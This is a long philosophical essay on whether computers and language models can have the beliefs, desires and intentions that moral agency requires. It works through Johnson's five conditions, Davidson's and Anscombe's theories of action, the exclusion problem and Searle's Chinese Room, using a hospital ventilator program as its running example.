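# Intentional mental states as reasons for action, and whether a computer can have them

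## The five conditions of moral action, and which of them a computer meets

A moral agent is someone whose acts other people can attribute to them and judge right or wrong. Adult humans are the standard example. A storm can damage a house, but nobody blames the storm. A common philosophical account of the difference is that a person's beliefs, desires and intentions cause their acts. Once computers began to steer vehicles, trade shares and run hospital equipment, philosophers had to ask whether this account could apply to them too.

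In *Computer systems*, Deborah Johnson (2006) listed five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as moral action, and argued that computers meet four of them. The one they fail is that the agent must have mental states, including an intention to act. She thought that no computer, however advanced, will ever meet this condition, and so no computer can be a moral agent on its own.

The agent, in this debate, is the one who acts, and the patient is the one on the receiving end. Behind the pair lies a plain contrast between activity and passivity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates with a fire and a log: the fire burns and the log undergoes the burning. In ethics both words narrow. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, defines a moral patient as anything to which harm matters morally, on whichever theory of morality one holds, and a moral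 agent as one who acts from reasons of their own to harm or benefit such a patient. Small children are patients without being full agents. Who else belongs among the patients depends on the theory: utilitarians count every being that can feel, while some environmental ethicists count species and ecosystems. (Software companies also use "agent" for any program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. That is a weaker sense, and a program can be an agent of that kind without being a moral agent at all.)

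### The five conditions

In Johnson's statement, somewhat shortened, the conditions are these:

1. There is an agent with an internal state, made up of beliefs, desires and other states that are about something. These are mental states, and one of them must be an "intending to act". Together they constitute a reason for acting.
2. There is an outward, embodied event: the agent does something, typically by moving its body.
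3. The internal state causes the outward event, so that the movement is "rationally directed" at some state of the world.
4. The outward behaviour has an outward effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, a recipient that the action can harm or help.

She took the list from an unpublished 2005 manuscript she wrote with Thomas Powers, and offered it as a summary of what contemporary action theory already holds. That is fair up to a point. The list follows what philosophers call the standard story of action, in which a desire for an end and a belief about how to reach it together cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement. Its best-known source is Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that an agent's reason for an act is also its cause. The story is probably the most widely accepted theory of intentional action, but it has serious rivals, and some philosophers doubt that an action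 can be divided into these parts at all. Powers kept using the account after the joint work ended, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion to hers.

Johnson briefly mentions a signal that turns off a life-support machine as one example of what a computer can do. Suppose a hospital program manages the ventilators on a ward, and a clerk puts another person's request to end treatment into the record of a man who has made no such request. The program reads the record, applies its rule that treatment stops when the patient withdraws consent, and sends a shutdown signal. The ventilator stops and the man dies. Now suppose a nurse is in charge of the ventilator instead. She reads the record, believes it, wants to respect the man's wish, forms the intention to switch off the ventilator, and presses the switch.

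The nurse meets all five conditions. Her reason for acting consists of her beliefs that the man wants the treatment to end and that the switch will end it, her desire to respect his wish, and her intention to press the switch. That reason causes her finger to move, which stops the ventilator and kills the man.

Small changes to the story show that the conditions can fail separately. If the nurse faints and her elbow hits the switch, the man still dies, but no reason of hers caused the movement, so she has not acted. Powers describes a similar case, in which a man trips and strikes someone with a blunt object, and reasonably adds that the man may still be to blame for carrying the object carelessly. If a backup battery keeps the ventilator running, the nurse has acted but without the effect. If the tube leads to a training dummy, there is an effect but no patient. The battery case also shows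 a weakness in the list, which fits completed harm better than attempted harm. Most people would blame a nurse whose attempted murder failed only because of a battery. This weakness does not bear on computers in particular.

From condition 2 onward, the program's case looks much like the nurse's. The computer sends a signal, its internal workings produced that signal, the ventilator stops, and the man dies. But where the nurse has a reason, the program has a stored record, a rule and a command. The dispute about condition 1 is over whether the record amounts to a belief, the rule to a desire and the command to an intention.

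### Three similar words and two kinds of explanation

Three of the central terms in that dispute look almost alike, which makes it harder to follow. *Intentionality* is philosophers' word for aboutness. It comes from the Latin *tendere*, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the image behind it is of the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. An *intentional state* is any state with that property: a belief that it is raining, a hope for promotion, a fear of spiders. The fear is an intentional state even though nobody fears spiders on purpose. An *intention* is one particular intentional state, that of being set on doing something, and it plays a special part in bringing about actions. The nurse's belief has intentionality because it is about the man, which makes it an intentional state, but only her being set on pressing the switch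 is an intention.

Things outside the mind can also have intentionality. The misfiled request is about somebody's wish, though the paper it is written on has no wishes. Johnson can therefore write without contradiction that computers have intentionality but lack intentions. She means that designers have directed computers at things in the world by building them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, extend this to technological artifacts in general and say expressly that this kind of intentionality requires neither intelligence nor consciousness.

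The same distinction matters for language models, which are neural networks that developers train to continue text and then usually to follow instructions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about things because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if Grindrod is right, whether the model does any of this intentionally would still be an open question, and producing words that are about things would not by itself give it a mind.

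Condition 1 also brings with it a particular kind of explanation. A causal explanation of why the ventilator stopped on the nurse's night describes nerve impulses, a contracting muscle and a broken circuit. A reason explanation is that the nurse believed the man had asked for the treatment to end and wanted to do as he asked. According to Johnson, all behaviour has a causal explanation, even a sneeze, but only an action has a reason explanation as well. She holds that moral agency is impossible where a reason explanation is impossible.

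People do give what sound like reason explanations for machines. An engineer who has read the logs might say that the program shut the ventilator off because it thought the man had withdrawn consent. Johnson treats such talk as metaphor. We may speak as if a computer's internal states were like a person's mental states, but she thinks that calling them mental on that basis stretches the word and blurs what moral agency is. Her opponents dispute that such talk is only metaphor.

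A reason, in this sense, need not be a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an act, reasons in the light of which someone acts, and reasons that explain the act, and uses Othello to show how they can differ. Nothing favours his killing Desdemona. Her supposed infidelity moves him to do it, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Similarly, nothing in the man's actual wishes favours stopping the ventilator, but the nurse's reasons still explain her act.

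The Othello case also shows where Johnson's wording has dated. She says that the mental states themselves constitute the reason, which was the usual view until about the turn of the century. Most philosophers who write on the subject now think that the agent's reason is what the agent believes (that the man asked), not the state of believing it. Even so, on nearly all the newer accounts an agent can act for a reason only by believing or knowing the thing in question, so a computer that could believe nothing would still have no reasons.

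### Are conditions 2 to 5 as easy as they look?

Johnson concedes that computers seem to meet conditions 2 to 5 "with little difficulty", meaning that one can plausibly argue that they do. The outward events she lists are changes to the pixels on a screen, sounds, and changes in other machines. Some of the effects are morally neutral, such as a slightly warmer room or a finished calculation. Others reach people, such as an offensive image, a virus planted in someone's computer, or the signal to the life-support machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a real case in which a machine's behaviour harmed people. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors were one cause among several, along with poor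 testing and a bad interface.

Text on a screen is a less obvious case of an embodied event than a beam of radiation. But it can be defended as one, because human speech and writing are also bodily movements, of the tongue or the hand, and people commit many wrongs through them, such as lying. If moving one's lips is enough of an event for a human liar, it seems arbitrary to demand more from a machine than changing pixels on a screen.

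It is less clear whose body is involved when a language model runs in a data centre and its answer appears on a telephone a thousand miles away, since the telephone's screen is hardly part of the computer that produced the answer. One could say that the outward event is the signal leaving the data centre, and that the lit pixels are an effect of that event and so belong under condition 4.

Descriptions of human action are just as loose. Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Davidson holds that these are three descriptions of one bodily movement. The way a description can stretch to include consequences is called the "accordion effect". We can say that the nurse moved her finger, pressed the switch or stopped the ventilator, just as we can say that the program sent a signal or stopped the ventilator. The boundary between event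 and effect shifts with the description, but wherever we draw it there is an event and an effect, so text on a screen meets this condition.

However, it passes only as an event. Suppose the hospital program also displays the text "Treatment stopped at the patient's request." Powers, who is otherwise friendly to machine agency, warns against treating such a line as the program's reason, and so against counting condition 1 as met along with condition 2. He argues that the sentences a computer displays are there for the user, and that agency depends on the internal states that produced the behaviour. The warning applies even more strongly to language models, which produce fluent explanations of themselves on request. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook chapter, counts such self-reports as weak evidence about what happens inside the model.

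Condition 2, taken strictly, excludes harm caused by doing nothing. A program that fails to sound an alarm may kill as surely as one that sends a shutdown signal, even though it changes no pixel. But the condition also excludes a nurse who ignores an alarm, and philosophers have not settled whether anyone's omissions are actions. This is a problem with the condition itself, so it gives no ground for treating computers differently from people.

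Conditions 4 and 5 are harder for a computer to meet when a person stands between its output and the harm. In a variant of the hospital case, the program only displays a recommendation to stop treatment, and the nurse reads it and presses the switch. Computers often affect people in this way. Judges in several American states have consulted risk scores from software when deciding on sentences and parole, without fully understanding how the software arrived at them. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the automated Aegis defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly, but their captains did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s identification because they assumed that Aegis gave the cruiser's crew better information than their own.

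Does the harm in such cases count as an effect of the computer's behaviour? Condition 4 does not require an effect to be direct, and we do not require this with people. A doctor who orders treatment to be withdrawn has brought about what follows, although somebody else presses the switch. But the nurse who obeys could have refused. She pressed the switch for her own reason, and the order was only something she took into account. We would ordinarily say that the doctor *had the ventilator stopped*, but hesitate to say that the doctor *stopped it*.

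It seems better to say that the effect counts but is not due to the computer's behaviour alone. How much the person in the middle contributes varies widely, from a nurse who checks the record with the family to one who clicks "accept" forty times a shift. That variation matters a lot for deciding whom to blame, but it does not show that condition 4 fails.

The concession looks too quick for condition 3, which requires an internal state as the cause. Johnson herself asks what makes some of a computer's states internal and others outward, since all of them are physical. She notes that brain states are physical too, that the contrast between inner and outer comes from the tradition of dividing mind from body, and that using it may beg the question against machines. She replies that we tell inner from outer events in a computer in roughly the way we do in a human being, so the condition is no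 more of a problem for computers than for humans.

The boundary between a computer's inside and outside can perhaps be drawn only roughly. In a human being, the skin mostly marks it. The request in the record is outside the nurse, and her belief about it is inside. The program may hold only a copy of the record in memory, for a few thousandths of a second, while the record itself is stored on another company's server. A language model complicates the boundary further because it writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes input for the next. Any working it writes before its answer is therefore an output and, a moment later, one of the causes of what follows.

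Being inside the machine's casing does not settle whether a cause is "inner" either. Powers imagines two versions of a case in which a computer kills a man called Jones. In one, the killing results from the normal running of software that represents where Jones is standing, that he is to die, and that the computer should now use lethal force. In the other, an electrical surge flips some of the computer's circuits and the same thing happens. The surge takes place inside the machine, yet Powers would ascribe no agency to the machine on account of it. "Inner" should therefore mean something like "part of the system's normal working". The hospital program meets that definition, because its record, rule and command produced the signal in the normal way. Defined like this, "inner" is about as clear for a machine as condition 3 requires.

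The phrase "rationally directed" excludes things like boilers. A boiler that builds up pressure and bursts has an internal state that causes an outward event, and the event affects anyone standing nearby. Without the requirement of rational direction, boilers would meet four of the five conditions of moral action, which presumably nobody wants to say. In the nurse's case, her reason provides the direction, because she presses the switch *in order to* end the treatment. Johnson says that a computer's internal states are also rationally directed at producing its behaviour. But if the computer has no reasons, the direction must come from elsewhere, and on her account it comes from the people who designed and use the machine. Her summary a few lines later omits the phrase, and condition 3 there requires only that an internal state be the cause.

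A computer easily meets that thinner condition. It meets the full condition only if it also meets condition 1, because the internal state in condition 3 is the one described in condition 1. So of the four conditions that Johnson grants, three hold for computers on any fair reading, and the causal one holds in full only if the computer has a reason for acting.

### The conclusion in two steps, and two ways to answer it

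Johnson argues that computers fail condition 1 for two reasons. The first is that they do not have mental states. The second is that, even if someone could construe their states as mental, they would still lack intentions that arise from their own freedom, which she takes to be what makes morality possible. She concludes that computers "are not and can never be" autonomous, independent moral agents. Either reason would be enough if it held, so an opponent who accepts her account has to show both that the stored record is, or some day could be, something like a belief and that the command is an intention of the sort that freedom is supposed to supply.

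An opponent can also reject the account. Johnson says an opponent has two options, either to attack the traditional conditions and replace them or to keep them and show that computers meet them. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took the first option in 2004, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On their view, a system can be a moral agent if, at a suitable level of description, it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. It doesn't need free will, and it can be accountable for harm, meaning that people may correct or delete it, without being morally responsible. In 2006 John Sullins proposed a test that bears closely on the ward. He argued that a robot would be a full moral agent if it could do a human nurse's work without direct control and understood its role and duties in the health system.

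Powers makes the second move. He keeps the account he worked out with Johnson, including the requirement of intending, and argues that future computers could satisfy it because they could act on intentional states of their own. He reasons that human beings became moral agents by purely material means, so a computer could in principle have everything a moral agent needs. He does not think moral agency requires consciousness.

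Twenty years after Johnson's paper, the two sides still disagree about condition 1. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not moral agents, for reasons close to Johnson's: the aboutness of their words is borrowed, reasons do not guide their outputs, and the randomness with which a model picks its next word is not choice. Keshet does not dispute that the outputs can be morally assessed.

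## How a belief and a desire cause an action as its reason

Condition 1 on Johnson's list requires a reason made up of mental states, and condition 3 requires those states to cause the movement. In the 1950s, many philosophers would have thought it confused to combine these conditions. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, they were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They thought that even someone who said "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" was not citing the decision as a cause of the kneeling. In their view, giving someone's reason meant making sense of the act, which was different from looking for its causes. Donald Davidson did most to overturn that consensus, with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

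### Davidson's primary reason

Davidson thought that a reason explains an act only if it lets us see something the agent saw, or thought they saw, in the act. So anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, or "pro attitude", towards acts of a certain kind and believes that this act is of that kind. Davidson calls the pair the *primary reason*. Pro attitudes include desires, moral convictions, economic prejudices and passing urges, and a person can have one without judging the act worth doing. Davidson gives the example of a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but doesn't think it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in.

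The nurse at the ventilator has both the attitude and the belief, but she would normally mention only one ("He asked us to stop") because the other is obvious.

Davidson's exact condition also includes a description of the action. *R* is a primary reason why an agent did *A* under the description *d* only if *R* consists of the agent's pro attitude towards actions with a certain property and the agent's belief that *A*, under the description *d*, has that property. The nurse's primary reason therefore explains why she switched off the ventilator but not why she killed a man who wanted to live. These were the same act, but she did not believe she was killing a man who wanted to live. In one of Davidson's later examples, a man who wants to fly to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. His reasons explain why he boarded a plane marked "London" but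 not why he boarded a plane to Ontario, unless we add that the plane was going there.

Johnson's list also requires an "intending to act", which Davidson's 1963 paper does not include. At the time, Davidson held that the phrase "the intention with which she did it" only redescribes the act in terms of its reason and does not name a state. He changed his mind after noticing that someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it. Michael Bratman and others later gave intentions a role of their own.

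### Having a reason and acting on it

Nothing in the account so far requires the belief and desire to cause the action. Davidson argues that they must, because a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. According to Davidson, the haircut is his reason because that desire and belief caused him to go and the other pair did not.

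The answer matters more in the hospital case. Suppose the nurse knows that the patient has left her money. She wants to respect his wish, she also wants the money, and she believes that pressing the switch will achieve both. Our judgment of her depends heavily on which desire moved her, and we can't learn that from a list of everything she believed and wanted. She may not know either. Davidson imagines someone who has two motives for poisoning Charles, to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and who is wrong about which one caused the act.

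This is more a challenge to the other side than a proof. A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's targets, had described a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden thought we explain the movement by its context, in which the man is driving, a turn is coming, and he knows he ought to signal. Davidson replied that this shows the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but does not show that he raised it for that reason. Some philosophers who reject the causal account have since answered with counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. She would have eaten it even if it had not been delicious, but not if it had not been healthy, so health was her reason. These philosophers add that her purposes, not causes, make these statements true. This is a fair answer, but many philosophers think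 causation consists in facts of this kind, so the view may be closer to Davidson's than it looks.

Melden also argued that a desire to signal cannot cause the signalling, because causes and effects must be logically independent and nothing would count as intentional signalling without the desire. But a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, and the sun and the burn are still separate things. Others objected that causes require laws, and that no strict law connects reasons with actions. Davidson agreed that there is no such law, but replied that one event can cause another even if no law describes them in the terms we use. Suppose Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports on page 13 the catastrophe it caused. Nobody expects a law linking events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Some law in the vocabulary of physics covers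 the case, but we can know that the hurricane caused the catastrophe without knowing that law.

Melden also worried that if causes inside a person produce what the person does, then the person is a helpless victim of those causes. People similarly say that a program does nothing and that its states merely produce an output. Davidson answered that Melden's worry assumes every cause needs somebody to do the causing. Some causes have no agent behind them, including the states of a person that are reasons as well as causes. If he is right about the nurse, then the fact that inner states produce a machine's output does not show that the machine does nothing. That would require showing that none of those states is a reason.

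### Reasons that favour, move and explain

Othello's case showed that what favours an act, what moves the agent and what explains the act can differ, but they can also coincide. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity favours introducing it, and may also be what moves her. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in child obesity would still favour the tax, but it wouldn't be her reason for introducing it.

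A fact can also explain an action without being anyone's reason for acting. The clerk's mistake explains why the nurse pressed the switch, but it was not her reason for pressing it. If she had known about the mistake, she would not have pressed the switch.

Davidson's primary reason is meant to explain the act because it is the reason that moves the agent. It justifies the act only in what he calls an "anaemic" sense, which is that from the agent's point of view there was something to be said for the act.

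The hospital program can have two of these kinds of reason even if no one credits it with a mind. If the patient really has withdrawn his consent, that fact favours stopping the ventilator, and the program stops it. If an engineer says that the reason for the shutdown was an entry in the consent field, she has explained the shutdown. Neither fact satisfies condition 1, which requires a reason in the light of which the program acted. Because English uses the word "reason" in all these cases, the engineer's remark can easily be mistaken for a claim that the program meets this condition.

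### The climber who lets go

Davidson saw that an act is not always intentional when the agent has a primary reason for it and that reason causes it. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his grip. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They are a reason for loosening his grip, and they cause it to loosen, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a wayward, or deviant, causal chain.

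The causal chain can also go wrong outside the body. Suppose a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, but most people would hesitate to say that he killed intentionally. A plausible fix for such cases is to require that events roughly follow the agent's plan, since this man did not plan a stampede.

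The climber's case is harder. One proposal is that an intention must cause the movement immediately, with no attack of nerves in between. Davidson had already seen a problem with any solution that simply adds another mental state. Even if the climber's thoughts make him *want* to loosen his hold, we still have to say how that want must cause the loosening. Another proposal is that an intentional movement would have varied with the circumstances. Someone letting go on purpose would have opened his hand differently if the rope had been sticky, whereas the unnerved man's hand would have moved in the same way. Harry Frankfurt argued against looking only at what comes before a movement, because in a real action the agent guides the movement as it happens. More recently, philosophers who draw on cognitive science have attributed the failure to a lapse of attention or to a fault in the fine-grained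 control of the muscles.

None of these has won general agreement. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, and called the resulting account "incomplete and unsatisfactory". He still believed that reasons are causes. He had failed to define intentional action in causal terms, but something can have causes of a certain kind even if nobody can define it by those causes.

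The proposals about sensitivity and guidance seem the most promising, since they explain what is wrong with the climber's movement as well as ruling it out. They also apply to machines. Suppose the hospital program applies its rule and issues the shutdown command, but the command never reaches the ventilator. Instead, the program's log entry fills the disk, and the system crashes, which stops the ventilator. The record and the rule called for a shutdown and caused one, but not by the normal route. Engineers can test for the normal route by asking whether the program would have sent the signal again if the ventilator had kept running. Many control programs would. But a thermostat also keeps correcting until the room is warm, so this kind of sensitivity can distinguish a directed movement from a slip without showing that whatever directs it has desires.

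### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The main rival to Davidson's account comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, describes the approach as strikingly social because it begins from what people can ask one another. Not every answer that starts with "because" gives such a reason. *Anscombe's Intention*, a university guide to the book from God and the Good Life, explains that someone who spills water because of a fright has been caused to spill it, while someone who kills a man because he killed their father has acted on a reason.

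In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. If we ask why, the answer is that he is operating a pump. If we ask why he is doing that, the answer is that he is pumping water, and if we ask again, that he is poisoning the people in the house, since the water is poisoned. Each answer describes the same act more broadly, and together they show how he takes each thing as a means to the next. If he replies "I was not aware I was doing that", the question "Why?" does not apply, and his act is not intentional under that description.

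So on Anscombe's view people who act intentionally must know what they are doing, and they know it without observation. To find out what somebody else is writing on a board I have to look, but I don't have to look to know what I am writing. She borrows from Aquinas the formula that such knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". This need not mean that the knowledge comes first and gives the body a push. The agent's grasp of the act makes it the act that it is, and sets the standard for getting it right. If the nurse means to switch off ventilator four and presses the switch for ventilator five, the mistake lies in what she did. If a visitor watching her reports that she is switching off number four, the mistake lies in the report. (Whether Anscombe thought that practical knowledge is *also* a cause in the ordinary, pushing sense is something her readers still dispute.)

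The requirement that an agent know what she is doing seems too strong. A nurse pressing a stiff switch may have no idea whether it is working, but if it is, she is surely stopping the ventilator on purpose. The "I was not aware" reply shows at most that an intentional act cannot be entirely outside the agent's awareness. Anscombe's followers also have to account for the nurse who sincerely gives the wrong one of her two reasons, the case that Davidson's account handles best.

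If Anscombe is right, however, condition 3 is the wrong test for intentional action. An engineer could trace the shutdown signal back to the stored record and learn nothing about whether the program acted intentionally. The engineer would instead need to find out whether the program knows what it is doing without having to check. The simple hospital program does not, because it has no description of its own act.

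A language model in charge of the ward is a harder case. It will produce answers of the right form to the question "Why?", but Anscombe's view gives little weight to answers made up afterwards, so Powers's warning about displayed text still holds. Suppose, though, that before acting the model outputs a sentence saying it is going to stop ventilator four, and then sends the command to ventilator five. Its engineers would probably say that the mistake was in the command, not the sentence. Anscombe likewise places the mistake in the performance when someone botches what they intended to do. The likeness is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the model has an intention, because a railway timetable also sets a standard that the trains fail to meet, and a timetable has no knowledge. On Anscombe's view the model would need to have knowledge, which is at least as much as Davidson requires.

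### Do the neurons do all the work?

Davidson's account faces a further worry, whether or not it can handle the climber case. Suppose a physiologist traces every step from the nurse's brain to her finger, finds a sufficient physical cause for each, and never has to mention a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes this as the leading objection to the view that there are both physical causes and distinct mental ones. The objection rests on the principle that no event has more than one sufficient cause, so if the neurons are sufficient to move the finger, they exclude the belief as a cause.

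The same worry arises about a computer, with circuits in place of neurons. Powers replies that the objection applies equally to people, because nobody could identify a person's reason with one particular configuration of neurons either. The nurse and the program therefore face the same objection, but the reply does not resolve it for either of them.

Christian List and Peter Menzies give a direct answer in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009) by distinguishing what is sufficient for an effect from what makes a difference to it. In their example, taken from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at all red things and nothing else pecks at a crimson target. The target's crimson color was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too, so the target's redness made the difference.

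On their account, one thing makes a difference to another when two counterfactuals are true. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies them to a committee member who intends to vote "yes" and raises an arm:

1. Without the intention to vote "yes", the person would not have raised the arm.
2. With that intention, in other similar circumstances, the person would also have raised it.

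In an ordinary meeting, the arm would go up with the intention and stay down without it. The exact pattern of firing neurons is also sufficient for the arm to go up. But it isn't true that the arm would have stayed down without that exact pattern, because a slightly different one would have carried the same intention. The intention therefore made the difference, and the exact pattern was too specific to do so. The neurons still contribute, since an intention exists only when some pattern of firing realises it.

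List and Menzies connect this with experiments on monkeys. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time. The recordings were average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing give the same average, so they can all realise the same intention.

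List and Menzies explain "similar circumstances" using David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, on which "if *P*, then *Q*" is true when *Q* holds in all the possible situations closest to the actual one in which *P* holds. Lewis counts the actual situation as closer to itself than any other is, so counterfactual 2 would be true automatically whenever the intention and the movement both occurred. List and Menzies therefore let other situations tie with the actual one for closest. They show why this matters with a drug that cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. Taking more than 50 mg did not, because 100 mg would have failed, and neither did taking exactly 150 mg, because 200 mg would have worked.

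The higher-level state is not always the one that makes the difference. If the trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson, the target's being crimson would have made the difference, not its being red. List and Menzies prove that when a mental state makes a difference to behaviour, its actual neural realisation fails to make a difference exactly when the behaviour would still have occurred in some of the closest situations in which the mental state had a different realisation. Researchers have to settle empirically, for each system, whether this condition holds.

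Jaegwon Kim, the best-known defender of the exclusion principle, would not accept the test, because by causation he means one thing producing another. List and Menzies reply that nobody has made this notion clear, and that if it only means being reliably sufficient, it is too weak. For example, a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but has nothing to do with it. Their reply rules out one reading of "production", though perhaps not the underlying idea that makes it attractive. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account. He develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work that casts doubt on their claim that the exclusion principle fails for difference-making causes.

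The test also has gaps that matter for reasons in particular. List and Menzies set aside cases in which a backup cause would have produced the same effect, and the nurse may be such a case. If greed would have moved her hand without respect for the patient, then her respect made no difference by this test, even if she acted from it. The counterfactuals about Mary's asparagus have the same problem. The climber's wish may well pass the test, too. He would have held on without it, and with it his nerve might fail him again on another day on a similar rock face. So the test can answer the exclusion worry without showing whether a reason caused the act in the right way.

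List thinks we should ask whether an AI system's representations and goals sometimes explain what it does better than its low-level states do. In the hospital program they clearly do. The signal would not have gone out if the record had not shown that the patient had withdrawn consent, but it would still have gone out if the record had been stored at a different memory address or on a different server. So the exact pattern of voltages did not make the difference. But a vending machine's count of the coins also passes this test, and hardly anyone would say that the machine believes it has been paid.

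## Whether a computer's internal states are mental: meaning and consciousness

One explanation of why the vending machine believes nothing is that its count of coins means nothing to it. The count is about money only because engineers built the machine to track money. Another explanation is that the machine isn't conscious, so it feels nothing and is aware of nothing. Johnson's claim that computers have no mental states could rest on either explanation, but the two are different. A newborn baby presumably feels a great deal while believing very little, and some philosophers think a machine could have many beliefs without being able to feel.

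### Original and derived intentionality

The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because people use it that way. The shopper's own thought seems to be about milk without anyone interpreting it. Philosophers who follow John Haugeland say that the thought has *original* intentionality and that the list has only *derived* intentionality. If a computer's states mean nothing to the computer, they all have only derived intentionality.

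John Searle gave the best-known argument for this view in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes the book gives as a reply, and passes them back. The book is so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the man understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle thought that a computer running a program is in the man's position, since it too handles symbols by their shape alone. The hospital program compares one stored string with another, and it would make the same comparison if the strings came from a bus timetable.

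Many critics replied that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man, who is only part of it, does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Others suggested giving the room cameras and limbs, and Searle answered that the cameras would only supply more symbols. That answer seems too quick. The Chinese Room shows that following rules about shapes does not guarantee meaning. But a symbol that reliably varies with something in the world has a connection to it that the symbols in the closed room lack, and meaning might consist partly in such connections.

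Fred Dretske built a theory of meaning on connections of this kind. In an old-fashioned thermostat, for example, a metal strip bends as the room warms, and its curve carries information about the temperature whether or not anybody looks at it. It is harder for such a theory to explain error. If a child holds a match under the strip, the strip could be misrepresenting the temperature of the room or correctly representing the temperature near the match. An engineer would say it misrepresents the room's temperature, but only because people install thermostats to measure rooms, so the standard of correctness comes from them.

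Haugeland thought the possibility of error showed that aboutness involves a norm as well as a fact. He also thought original intentionality requires far more than a thermostat can do. On his view, a thing cannot have it without being able to think about itself and its own thoughts, or the thoughts of others, or truth and error, or norms and values.

Johnson groups every computer with the thermostat. She holds that a computer's states are about things only in the way its designers build in along with its function. She adds that future computers, however independently they behave, will still be direct or indirect products of human behaviour and decisions. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, call this the independence argument. If it succeeds, having a designer undermines a machine's claim to moral agency even when the machine meets every other requirement.

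### Powers's lethal computer

Powers agrees with Johnson about most artifacts. A shovel's handle is in a sense about the human hand, and a ramp is about the people who use it in wheelchairs. This becomes obvious when the handle doesn't fit or the ramp is too steep. He calls this *external* intentionality and says the sentences on a computer's screen have it too. But he thinks a computer could also have *internal* intentional states, which would be its own reasons for acting.

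His case of the computer that kills Jones starts from a human killing. Smith wants to kill Jones, believes that a blow of a certain strength will do it, and, as he swings the weapon, intends to bring it down on Jones's head. The computer has three representations instead: Jones's coordinates in place of the belief, that Jones is to be killed in place of the desire, and the command to use force in place of the intention. Without the coordinates, the computer could not aim. Without the representation that Jones is to be killed, it would only track him, as a security camera does, and without the command nothing would happen.

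Powers considers the objection that, because programmers wrote the rules and commands, the computer seems to be only carrying out their reasons and unable to do otherwise. He replies that parents supply a child's DNA, and much of its upbringing consists of lessons that could be written down as instructions, yet nobody concludes that the child will never have reasons of its own. He thinks future computers will likewise depend on their blueprint, but it won't determine everything they do, because what they learn and experience will also influence them.

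This is a good answer to the independence argument. A nurse who learned from her mother to respect patients' wishes does respect them, and the respect is her own. But everyone already agrees that the nurse's states mean something to her. The analogy shows that a state can come from outside and become one's own, but not that this happens in a computer.

The three representations can differ in where they get their meaning. Suppose that a programmer watched Jones take up his usual position and typed in the coordinates. The numbers are then about Jones only because she meant them to be, and if he moves a yard to the left, the computer will fire at the spot he left. Now suppose that the computer has a camera, updates the coordinates as Jones walks around, and checks his face before firing. The programmer could forget Jones, or rename the variable "X17", and the computer would still track him.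 There is a much stronger case that this representation is about Jones in its own right.

A camera does nothing comparable for the representation that Jones is to be killed. Someone who wanted Jones dead put his name on a list, and apart from that entry, nothing in how the machine works makes his death matter to it. Powers's example is therefore a stronger case for machine beliefs than for machine desires.

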